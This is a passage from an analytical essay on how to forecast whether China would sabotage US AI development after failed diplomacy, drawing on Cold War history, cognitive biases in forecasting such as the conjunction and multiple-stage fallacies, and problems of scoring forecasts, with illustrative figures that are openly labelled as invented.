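If the American agencies are right, China prepares years ahead to cause disruption. But they describe preparation for a military crisis, most plausibly over Taiwan, not for a failure to agree on AI. They also didn't name AI companies as targets. Data centers need electricity and communications, so the same kind of access could be useful against AI development, but China could have that option without intending to use it. Volt Typhoon is therefore stronger evidence of what China could do at short notice than of what it would do if talks failed.

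### An unused war plan and a hidden concession

Governments also prepare for things that they never do. Between the world wars, the US Army and Navy wrote War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included invading Canada. The secretaries of war and the navy approved it in 1930, and the government declassified it in 1974. It was one of a set of color-coded plans, each for a different opponent. A spy who found it in 1935 and concluded that war with Britain was likely would have been wrong, because military staffs routinely plan for remote possibilities as well as probable ones.

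War Plan Red also illustrates why famous cases are a biased sample. The Soviet deployment is famous because the Soviet Union carried it out. Governments have destroyed many unused plans or kept them secret, so nobody can count how many secret plans exist for each one carried out. A forecaster who mostly remembers the plans that governments carried out will overestimate how often they do so.

A way out of a crisis can also be kept secret. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on October 27, 1962. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Soviets would withdraw their missiles from Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the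 Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months."

According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only nine American officials knew about the deal, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal. Kennedy and McNamara also denied it to the Italian prime minister when he raised the possibility. Khrushchev's memoirs mentioned the promise in 1974, according to the National Security Archive, but the surviving American officials did not fully acknowledge it until 1989.

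Kennedy had another fallback, which Rusk revealed 25 years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JFK Was Ready to Trade, Didn't Have To*. On Kennedy's instructions, Rusk dictated a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, in which the UN secretary general would propose that both sides withdraw their missiles. Kennedy could then have accepted a UN proposal instead of a Soviet demand. He never needed the plan, because Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles first.

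A forecaster who followed only the public exchanges that October would have underestimated the chance of a settlement, and so would some insiders. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, was convinced that his superiors had rejected a trade, and was puzzled that some colleagues thought Kennedy had approved one.

Kennedy made the concession within days of learning about the missiles, so it was not a plan from years before. It still undermines the inference from the two premises to the conclusion. Leaders may have secret offers as well as secret weapons, so anyone who raises the probability of sabotage because of what governments hide should also consider whether hidden offers make failed talks less likely.

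### With a plan and without one

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the plan. Suppose that if China has a secret plan to sabotage American AI, talks fail 80% of the time, and sabotage then follows 70% of the time. If it has no plan, talks fail 60% of the time, and sabotage then follows 10% of the time. The joint probability of failed talks and sabotage is therefore

80% × 70% = 56% with a plan, and

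60% × 10% = 6% without one.

If the forecaster puts the chance of a plan at 20%, for example, her overall probability is 20% × 56% + 80% × 6% = 16%.

| Chance that a plan exists | Talks fail and sabotage follows | Sabotage, given that talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 80% | 46% | 61% |

Three forecasters could agree on all four of the original probabilities and still give answers that differ by a factor of almost three, because they disagree about how likely it is that a secret plan already exists, which none of them can observe. More research on how negotiations usually go would not help much. If there is a 50% chance that a plan exists, raising the chance that talks fail when there is no plan from 60% to 70% adds only half a percentage point to the joint probability.

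The plan links the two steps, as the pace of AI progress did in the earlier calculation with Delaney's figures. But it may only be a sign of distrust, so persuading China to abandon it might help the talks little.

The 70% also depends on what counts as a plan. It might be reasonable if "plan" means that the leadership has decided to attack if talks fail and has the necessary access. It is far too high if "plan" means a study that a staff officer wrote as an exercise. If the probability of sabotage after failed talks is only 15% with this looser kind of plan, the joint probabilities in the table become 7%, 9% and 11%, and the existence of a plan hardly matters. Forecasters can mistakenly switch definitions, using the loose one to argue that a plan almost certainly exists and the strict one to argue that China would carry it out.

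The same calculation can include hidden concessions. Suppose the odds that a secret plan exists are even. If a hidden concession reduced the chance that diplomacy fails from 80% to 50% in the futures with a plan, the joint probability of sabotage and failed diplomacy would fall from 31% to 20.5%.

Forecasters also risk counting secret plans twice. The base rate of sabotage in past disputes already includes the effects of such plans, because some of the states involved had them and some did not. A forecaster who starts from that rate and adds ten points because China might have a plan needs a reason to think that a plan is more likely now than it was in those disputes, such as evidence of new preparation or a stronger motive.

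### Proposals to write such plans

People are publicly recommending more planning, which is one reason to expect it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the United States should do if it brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a "Geopolitics Division" that would track rivals' progress and write detailed response plans for situations such as threats of military action, theft of model weights and an adversary developing AGI. She also wants the project's leaders to consider how they would handle attempted sabotage by hostile states as the work nears completion.

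In their case for MAIM, Hendrycks and his co-authors go further and argue that states should be ready to sabotage a rival's project. Chinese planners can read such ideas when American analysts publish them, and have probably thought of similar ones themselves. It would be surprising if no one in either government had written about what to do when a rival approaches superintelligence.

But this is mostly evidence for plans in the loose sense, which make only a small difference to the forecast. Many of the plans would not involve sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse's division would also prepare for high-stakes diplomacy, and she wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the race and seeking an international agreement to slow development. If both governments followed her advice, each would have plans for responding to an attack and for negotiating a pause. In October 1962 the State Department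 wrote a plan for negotiation called "Political Path." Its options included putting the missile bases in both Cuba and Turkey under United Nations control, according to the National Security Archive.

### Plans that depend on a mistaken belief

The United States and China have to act with limited knowledge of each other's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons for this. The things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centers, may be a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. Breakthroughs may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice and respond. The work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying on a rival's progress can also look like an attempt to steal its technology, which makes both sides more secretive.

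R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example of the first problem. DeepSeek developed it for considerably less than leading American models cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. China can probably learn about American AI more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese AI, because security at American AI companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that has more power to watch for spies. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which American analysts can then examine.

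These problems can lead American officials to overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only building a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that had put China ahead.

The same applies to a Chinese plan. Suppose China would use its plan only if it believed that the United States was within a year of superintelligence. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the United States is really that close, and that China would recognize this 60% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, China would mistakenly believe it 15% of the time. All of these figures are invented. The probability that China holds the belief is

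20% × 60% + 80% × 15% = 12% + 12% = 24%

and half of that comes from false alarms. A forecaster who considered only the real state of American AI would miss half of the cases in which China might act.

Estimating another government's beliefs is difficult even in hindsight. Kent had spent much of his career studying Soviet intentions. Two years after the missile crisis, he speculated that Soviet leaders might have sent missiles because they thought American resolve had weakened. But Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion.

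### What silence is worth as evidence

To judge whether China has a secret plan when no sign of one has appeared, a forecaster has to ask how often a real plan would become visible. A skeptic may take the lack of signs to mean that there probably isn't a plan, while someone more worried may reply that a secret plan would leave no sign.

Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that a plan exists, and that signs of one never appear by mistake. If a real plan would leave a public sign in only 10% of years, a quiet year lowers her probability to

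(50% × 90%) / (50% × 90% + 50% × 100%) = 47%

With the figures in the previous table, a quiet year lowers her forecast of failed talks and sabotage only from 31% to 30%. If a real plan would leave a sign in 80% of years, a quiet year would lower the probability of a plan to 17% and the forecast to 14%. If it would leave a sign in only 10% of years, five quiet years would still lower the probability of a plan to 37%, provided that each year brings an independent chance of a leak.

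Silence about a secret plan may show very little, and it is evidence for the plan only if silence is more likely when the plan exists than when it doesn't. For example, if Chinese researchers had regularly published on how to corrupt the training of AI models and then all stopped, the sudden silence would be a sign of a plan. Usually, though, a forecaster who becomes more confident in a plan each time she fails to find it is making a mistake.

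The Soviets hid their missile deployment in Cuba so carefully that a lack of reports should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether missiles were there. Soviet survey teams posed as agricultural specialists. Crews unloaded missiles only at night, with ships and ports blacked out, and drivers moved them between midnight and 5 a.m. The soldiers wore Cuban uniforms and were forbidden to give orders in Russian. When the preparatory survey ended, only 15 people in the Cuban government and army knew about the missile troops. In its September 18 cable, the CIA mentioned that senior officials knew the Soviets might be able to hide later developments once their new antiaircraft missiles were working. The first missiles had been unloaded only ten days earlier, so there had also been little time to detect them.

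Official denials are often even weaker evidence. American leaders denied the Jupiter deal to keep it secret, but they would also have denied it if it had never existed. China would presumably deny being behind Volt Typhoon in either case. If a government would deny an accusation whether or not it was true, its denial should not change the forecast.

### Signs that would change the forecast

Outsiders can't see secret plans, so a forecaster can use them to defend almost any probability without saying anything that evidence could count against. If she gives sabotage a 46% chance and none happens, she can say the plan was never carried out. She can also defend a 16% forecast after an attack by saying nobody could have known about the plan. A colleague who expects a peaceful outcome can appeal to secret concessions in the same way.

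Kent warned against the related temptation to list the worst things an adversary could do and predict that it may do them all. An analyst who does this can never be blamed for missing a threat, but policymakers may stop listening or become so frightened that they choose a disastrous policy. Saying "China may already have a plan" without giving a probability can have the same effect.

A forecaster can avoid this by defining what she means by a plan, stating how likely she thinks it is that one exists, and naming in advance the signs that would change her mind. For each sign, she needs to estimate how likely it would be with a plan and without one. The figures in this table are invented. She again starts with a 50% chance that China has decided to sabotage American AI if talks fail and has the access to do it.

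| What she learns within a year | Chance if there is a plan | Chance if there is no plan | New probability of a plan | New forecast of failed talks and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find Chinese access to AI data centers that has no obvious use for spying | 30% | 5% | 86% | 49% |
| Chinese military journals discuss disrupting a rival's AI development | 60% | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| A credible leaked document describes the plan | 3% | 0.3% | 91% | 51% |
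| A thorough search of the main AI data centers finds no such access | 60% | 95% | 39% | 25% |

Each row considers one discovery on its own. The military articles would be alarming but would barely change the forecast, because officers might well write them even if there were no plan. The leaked document would be strong evidence, but even if the plan is real, there is a 97% chance that no such leak appears that year, so its absence is almost no evidence against the plan. The fourth row is useful because it describes a discovery that could lower the forecaster's estimate. If her list had no such discovery, she should suspect that she chose the items to protect her estimate.

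In the new forecasts, a discovery changes only the probability that a plan exists. In practice, finding Chinese hackers in a data center would make a plan seem more likely to exist, but the company would then remove them, which would make the plan harder to carry out. She would therefore also have to lower her 70%.

She should also decide beforehand how to handle weak signs. Kent's board reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant change. That kept its analysts from rewriting dozens of estimates every day. Kent doubted that the early reports from Cuba justified more than softening the words "highly unlikely" and noting the uncertainty.

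But several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that the missiles were there, and then received three independent reports, each twice as likely if the missiles were there as if they were not. The first report would raise her probability to 18%, and all three would raise it to 47%. If she discarded each report because it was too weak to justify a revision by itself, she would stay at 10%. Kent would answer that a thousand reports contain a few that fit almost any theory, so each one may deserve much less weight. The analyst can account for this by using a ratio smaller than two.

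## Why detailed stories seem too likely and long chains too unlikely

The way a forecaster combines her evidence about talks, motives and secret plans can bias her answer. She will tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story if she judges it by how likely it feels, and to underestimate it if she splits the story into many steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Psychologists have studied the first error for decades. The second has a shorter history, and its best-known example is a forecast about Donald Trump.

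### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants in an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

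The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more probable than the suspension, because any future that contains both events contains the suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman call this error, judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts, the conjunction fallacy.

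They think the invasion raised the estimates because it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. People naturally judge how strongly a cause would produce an effect, and that judgment affects how likely they think it is that both will happen. A second pair of questions at the congress fits this explanation. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. The gap is smaller than in the first pair, perhaps because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

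A cause therefore raises a story's apparent likelihood most when readers would not have thought of it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction, although the added motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defense.

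There are two serious objections to the Istanbul result. One is that no forecaster saw both questions, so nobody contradicted himself. The people who judged the suspension alone had to think of their own causes and may have overlooked a Polish crisis. If so, their 0.14% may have been too low and the other group's 0.47% reasonable. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which one is wrong. A story can sometimes correct an underestimate by reminding people of a real danger.

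The other objection is that respondents asked about an invasion and a suspension may have estimated the chance of a suspension if there was an invasion, which could easily be higher than the chance of a suspension overall. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that people deliberately read the question this way, but they think the conditional estimate comes to mind first and raises their answer. The answers give some support to this view, since 0.47% seems very low for a complete break in relations once Soviet troops had entered Poland.

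Their other experiments partly answer both objections, because the same people compared the two statements directly. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. Only 29% of another group made the error when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, so the link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of it. Wording also matters, since people make far fewer of these errors when asked to count cases instead of judging probabilities. Some later psychologists attribute much of the effect to how people interpret ordinary words.

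Tversky and Kahneman also argue that when people think in stories, an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A treaty on AI makes a good story, with an invitation, a concession and a signing ceremony. The talks could fail because of an election, a spy scandal, a quarrel over inspections or dozens of other things, so a story about any one of them will seem less likely than failure really is.

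### The experts who reached 158%

Imagining several stories can be as misleading as imagining one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades measuring the accuracy of political experts, reported a test of scenario exercises in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterward the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

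Exactly one of those futures had to happen, so the probabilities should still have added up to 100%. Each future seemed more likely while the experts were thinking about it in detail, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate. They also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen, so the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs," who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes," who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but the exercise misled them most, especially on subjects they specialized in. Hedgehogs inflated the odd possibilities less because they dismissed them. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review for investors of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in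 which things stayed as they were, and that it grew worse as a scenario became more detailed.

So an open-minded China specialist who spends a week imagining how talks might collapse and sabotage might follow will come away with more ideas, as intended, but she will probably also assign each one a higher probability. Some increase is justified if she discovers a danger she had overlooked, but not if she has only pictured the danger more vividly.

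### Trump's six stages

A forecaster could try to avoid these errors by ignoring the story and multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, did something like this in August 2015, when he estimated Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that he thought Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all," "Heightened scrutiny," "Iowa and New Hampshire," "Winnowing," "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame." Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six of these gives

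0.5⁶ = 0.0156

or about 2%.

Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's estimate as a clear example of how a forecaster can reach too low a probability by listing many stages and underestimating the probability of each. He had earlier called this error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people can commit it while trying hard to avoid the conjunction fallacy.

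Part of the problem is that people do not fully suppose that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith warned about his own chain of premises. According to Arbital, Trump had passed four stages by late March 2016 and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while two remaining stages at 50% each would have given him 25%. Surviving four difficult stages shows that a candidate is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the fifth should be higher than they seemed at the start. Success can also directly make later stages easier. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* notes that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt the contest in his favor.

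People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Writing 99% feels reckless, so a forecaster may write 90% for something she has almost no doubt about. The difference is trivial for one step, but the chance that ten steps all happen is about 90% if each is given 99%, and about 35% if each is given 90%. Someone who wants to make an event look unlikely can exploit this by adding nearly certain steps and giving each a probability of around 90%.

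The third mechanism is leaving out other routes. A stage that looks necessary may be only one way to reach the outcome. Trump lost Iowa but won New Hampshire and then the nomination, so a forecaster who had required him to win both states would have ruled out his nomination. Adding routes can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely. If, to use invented figures, there are eight independent routes to sabotage, each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is 15%. A forecaster who finds 2% too extreme and writes 5% for each will get 34%. Tetlock's experts seem to have made a similar mistake when they imagined many ways for Canada to break up.

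Silver's 2% may not have been as bad as it looks. Suppose he had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given the last two a combined 75%, as the markets later did. His estimate would have been

0.5⁴ × 0.75 = 0.047

or about 5%, which is three times as high but still low. Another version of the article, also called *Multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that a low probability in advance might have been right, since Trump's success surprised many people. Its criticism is limited to the 50% for each of the last two stages. Silver himself later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong," according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. That is a verdict on his site's coverage as a whole, and one nomination can't show how much of the error came from multiplying stages.

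By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of the steps correctly gives the probability of a particular route, provided each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends multiplying on more practical grounds. Yudkowsky had criticized Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replies that he had wanted it to work and would have signed up if the estimate had reached a threshold he set in advance. He argues that listing steps makes people think through an uncertain subject and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, which is expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

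van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, connects Yudkowsky's argument with the older claim that people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain. One reason for the habit might be that events in everyday life are seldom independent. If the first few steps of a plan go well, the rest often do too, so someone who doesn't multiply will not usually be far wrong. The habit is much more dangerous in a story whose steps really are separate pieces of luck.

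### One story and three probabilities

A single passage can produce both errors. This one is invented:

> In the spring of 2028, American and Chinese negotiators open talks in Geneva on limiting AI. Two weeks later a newspaper reveals that Chinese spies have stolen the weights of an American model, and the talks collapse. Chinese intelligence then reports that an American company has begun a training run that could automate AI research. China's leaders conclude that waiting is too dangerous and order sabotage. Their hackers, who have had access to the company for two years, ruin the training run.

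Geneva, the spring and the two weeks help a reader picture the events, but they don't make sabotage any more likely. They make the story less probable, because it would not fit talks that opened in Singapore in the autumn. The two years of access are more persuasive because they explain how the hackers got in so quickly, which a reader might have doubted. But hackers who had broken in only a month before the sabotage could do the same damage, so this detail also excludes some futures in which sabotage happens.

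The newspaper report is the most misleading detail because it really would make a collapse more likely. Suppose that talks collapse 90% of the time if a theft becomes public while they are under way and 70% of the time if none does, and that there is a 25% chance of such a report. (All the figures for this story are invented.) The overall chance that the talks collapse is then

25% × 90% + 75% × 70% = 75%

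but the chance that a report appears and the talks collapse is only 25% × 90%, or 22.5%. A reader who remembers the 90% will find the story convincing and may forget that the report has to appear first. If a real newspaper published such a report, a forecaster should raise her estimate of a collapse. If a novelist invents one, she should not.

Now suppose a skeptic splits the passage into eight steps. Each seems likely but not certain, so he gives them all 80%. The result is

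0.8⁸ = 0.168

or about 17%. A colleague goes through the same list more slowly, supposing each time that everything before it has happened.

| Step | Skeptic | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments open talks on limiting AI | 80% | 80% |
| The press reports a Chinese theft of model weights | 80% | 25% |
| The talks collapse | 80% | 90% |
| Chinese intelligence reports a decisive American training run | 80% | 85% |
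| China's leaders conclude that waiting is too dangerous | 80% | 70% |
| They order sabotage | 80% | 90% |
| Their hackers have access to the company | 80% | 95% |
| The attack ruins the training run | 80% | 80% |
| All eight steps | 17% | 7% |

The colleague's total is lower, mostly because 80% was far too high for the newspaper report. But she gives some of the other steps much more than 80%. For example, the skeptic may have estimated the chance that Chinese hackers have access to a particular American company, which is quite uncertain. She estimates the chance that they have access given that China's leaders have just ordered them to attack it, and leaders would seldom give that order if they knew the hackers had no access.

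The 7% is her probability for the story as told, apart from details such as Geneva that are not among the eight steps. An official is more likely to want the probability that talks collapse and sabotage follows, whether or not a newspaper exposed a theft. To find it, the colleague drops the second step and uses the overall 75% chance of a collapse. If the report makes no difference to the later steps, she gets

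0.8 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.244

or about 24%. The skeptic's 17% is therefore more than twice her probability for the story but well below her probability for the event that the official cares about. Her 24% is still a little low, because China might sabotage the company for some other reason after the talks collapse.

The skeptic's total also depends on how many steps he uses. If he split each of his eight steps into two and gave all 16 a probability of 80%, he would get less than 3% without having learned anything new about China. To stay consistent with his original figures, he would have to give each half about 89%, since 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8.

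The list still helps people locate a disagreement. If a third analyst puts the chance that China's leaders will think waiting too dangerous at 20% instead of 70%, but accepts the colleague's other figures, her probability for the event is 7% instead of 24%. The two of them then know they need to talk to people who study the Chinese leadership.

### Comparing the whole with the parts

The two errors push estimates in opposite directions, so a forecaster can check her estimate for the whole event against the product of the probabilities of its steps. She should write down her estimate for the whole before listing any steps, because the product will be hard to ignore once she has seen it. It is better still if one person estimates the whole and another estimates the steps.

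Suppose she gives the whole event 40% and then splits it into eight steps whose product is 17%. Averaging the two numbers would hide the inconsistency. She can instead work out how likely the steps would have to be for the 40% to be right. The eighth root of 0.4 is about 0.89, so the steps would need to average about 89% instead of 80%. She can then go through them and ask whether 89% is believable for a typical step once the earlier ones have happened. If it isn't, and she can think of no other important routes to the event, her 40% was probably too high, perhaps because she had a vivid story in mind. If many of the steps are nearly certain, the 17% was too low.

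She can also merge two neighboring steps and estimate them again as one. The new estimate should equal the product of the old ones. If merging steps keeps raising the overall probability, her separate estimates were probably too low.

A group of forecasters can test itself for the conjunction fallacy by repeating the Istanbul experiment. Half of the group estimates the chance of Chinese sabotage in 2028, and the other half estimates the chance of a collapse in talks followed by Chinese sabotage in 2028. If the second half's average is clearly higher, mentioning the collapse probably made sabotage seem more likely, though with only a few people in each half the difference could be chance. The group should then discuss whether the first half overlooked something or the second half found the story too convincing.

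Putting the two questions side by side may not prevent the error, since most of the students made it with both statements about heart attacks in front of them. Spelling out the logic seems to help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about bets on die rolls, 76% of 88 students accepted the correct argument when it was written out beside a tempting wrong one. A forecaster can spell out the logic of her own story by writing, "Every time talks collapse and China commits sabotage, China commits sabotage."

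Finally, she should list outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and make sure their probabilities add up to 100%. Scaling the numbers down to reach that total can leave them distorted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she starts with a 60% chance of no agreement and no sabotage, a 25% chance of no agreement with sabotage, and a 15% chance of an agreement. After a scenario exercise, she raises these to 68%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 158%, the same total as for Tetlock's experts on Canada. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, with probabilities of 43%, 32% and 25%. The chance of no agreement and no sabotage has then fallen from 60% to 43%, perhaps only because that outcome made the least interesting story.

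According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out his experts' contradictions, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the proportions the exercise had suggested. Limited evidence suggests that such exercises reduce accuracy, which is a reason to start from the original figures. The forecaster can then change a figure only if she can name something she learned during the exercise and adjusts the other outcomes by the same total in the opposite direction.

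Training in these habits appears to help. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants learned to write scenarios whose probabilities add up to 100%, and others learned probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes it as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgment. The training covered several techniques, so the improvement can't be credited to the 100% rule alone.

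## Whether the forecasts can be checked

The organizers of that tournament could tell that training helped because they scored many forecasts against what later happened. Forecasts of Chinese sabotage and failed diplomacy are much harder to score because many of the steps will never be reached, and a successful attack may stay secret for years.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of ten events is perfectly calibrated if three of them happen. That doesn't make her forecasts very useful, since anyone who knew that about three in ten such events happen could have given the same forecasts without looking at the individual cases.

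The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also depends on how well a forecaster tells the cases apart. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster with ten events scores

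(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Suppose a colleague gave 60% to five of the events and 0% to the other five, and the three that happened were all among the first five. She is perfectly calibrated too, but her score is

(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

which is better because she correctly ruled out half the events.

Calibration can't be measured from a single event, because one event has no frequency to compare with the forecast. A single event does give a Brier score, but that score is mostly luck. For example, multiplying the three steps of Delaney's chain gave 25%, and adding an invented shared cause raised the result to 39%. If the true chance is 39%, the outcome fails to happen 61% of the time. In those cases, a forecast of 25% gets a better score (0.06) than the correct forecast of 39% (0.15). The correct forecast scores better only on average, by about 0.02 per event.

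### Steps that never come up

Judges can score a conditional forecast only if its condition holds. Otherwise they annul it, and it doesn't affect anyone's record. Delaney gives the first two steps of his chain a joint probability of 42%, so if his figures are right, there is a 58% chance that nobody will learn whether the United States would back down, which is the third step. Testing that step 40 times would take about 95 separate AI races (40 / 0.42).

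The first step makes this worse because it concerns what Chinese leaders expect. A judge could roughly measure a six-month delay to American AI, but could not read the leadership's private discussions to find out whether it feared disempowerment. Even if American AI were delayed and the United States backed down, judges might still disagree about whether those events tested Delaney's second and third figures.

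Eleven forecasters on the platform Metaculus estimated the chance that the United States and China would agree on an AI treaty. They gave it a 1% chance if the United States banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The TikTok condition resolved yes and the treaty question resolved no, so the 1% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001. The platform annulled the 5% forecast because its condition was not met, so that forecast has no score.

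A score of 0.0001 is very good, but so is the 0.0025 that a forecast of 5% would have scored in the same branch. If the true chance of a treaty was 5%, the probability of seeing no treaties would fall below 5% only after 59 comparable cases (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

The forecasters' more interesting claim, that a treaty was five times as likely without a ban or a sale, can't be checked because only one of the two branches happened. An advocate who wanted to make a ban look disastrous for diplomacy could have entered 50% for a treaty in the branch without a ban or a sale. If she was confident that one of them would happen, she would have run almost no risk of being proved wrong.

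A partial remedy is to ask for the probabilities of all four combinations: a treaty and a ban or sale, a treaty alone, a ban or sale alone, and neither. Exactly one of these has to happen, so every forecaster gets a score. The advocate could still exaggerate with little risk to her score. If she gave the ban or sale a 98% chance, raising the chance of a treaty if there is no ban or sale from 5% to 50% would move less than one percentage point of probability from "neither" to "a treaty alone".

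### How many cases it would take

Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to each of 40 comparable events, and the outcome of one has no influence on the others. If she is right, the number that happen will average 10, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 2.7

Results more than two standard deviations from the average are rare, so she should start to doubt her 25% if the count reaches about 15.5. If the true chance is 39%, the count will average 40 × 0.39 = 15.6. Forty events are therefore about enough for a typical result to discredit her forecast. The general calculation is

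4 × 0.25 × 0.75 / (0.39 − 0.25)² ≈ 38

With 40 events, she would catch the error only about half the time, because the count will often fall below 15.5 even if the true chance is 39%. She would need about 80 events to catch it four times out of five.

There will be at most one US-China race to superintelligence. A forecaster could pool it with other rivalries and other technologies, but a 25% forecast might be right for AI even if similar events happened in 39% of the pooled cases. She could also pool all the questions she has ever answered, but that would test her general skill, not this forecast. Forty questions about the same two countries in the same year would count for far fewer than 40 independent cases, because a war over Taiwan could change most of the answers at once.

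### Attacks that stay hidden

Suppose that in 100 hypothetical situations China commits sabotage 30 times, but only 15 of the attacks are publicly attributed to it. A forecaster who said 30% every time would be exactly right, but judged by the public record, she would appear to have overstated the danger by a factor of two. Her Brier score on that record would also be worse than that of a forecaster who said 15% every time.

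| | Score if every attack is known | Score on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who says 30% | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Forecaster who says 15% | 0.233 | 0.128 |

The less accurate forecaster scores better when forecasts are checked against the public record. Both scores also improve when half the attacks are hidden, because it is easier to score well on rarer events. A platform that learned of fewer attacks could therefore report that its forecasters were improving.

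Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how long an attack can stay hidden. A security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010, about a year after that version began spreading. In 2013, researchers at the American company Symantec described an older version that was already circulating in November 2007. Stuxnet made centrifuges fail while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so Iranian engineers had reason to blame bad equipment.

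A judge at the end of 2008, more than a year after that older version of Stuxnet appeared, would have ruled that no such operation had taken place. At the end of 2010, a judge would have known about the attack but lacked firm evidence of who was behind it. The New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet, but neither government has officially confirmed it. A question about sabotage by a named country could therefore have taken almost five years to get even a probable answer.

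Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting only publicly attributed sabotage, which makes 15% the right answer in the example. Judges can settle that question, but a company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know about all the attacks. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing what share of attacks become public, which nobody can observe. A recorded rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate of 30% if half the attacks come to light, and with 60% if a quarter do.

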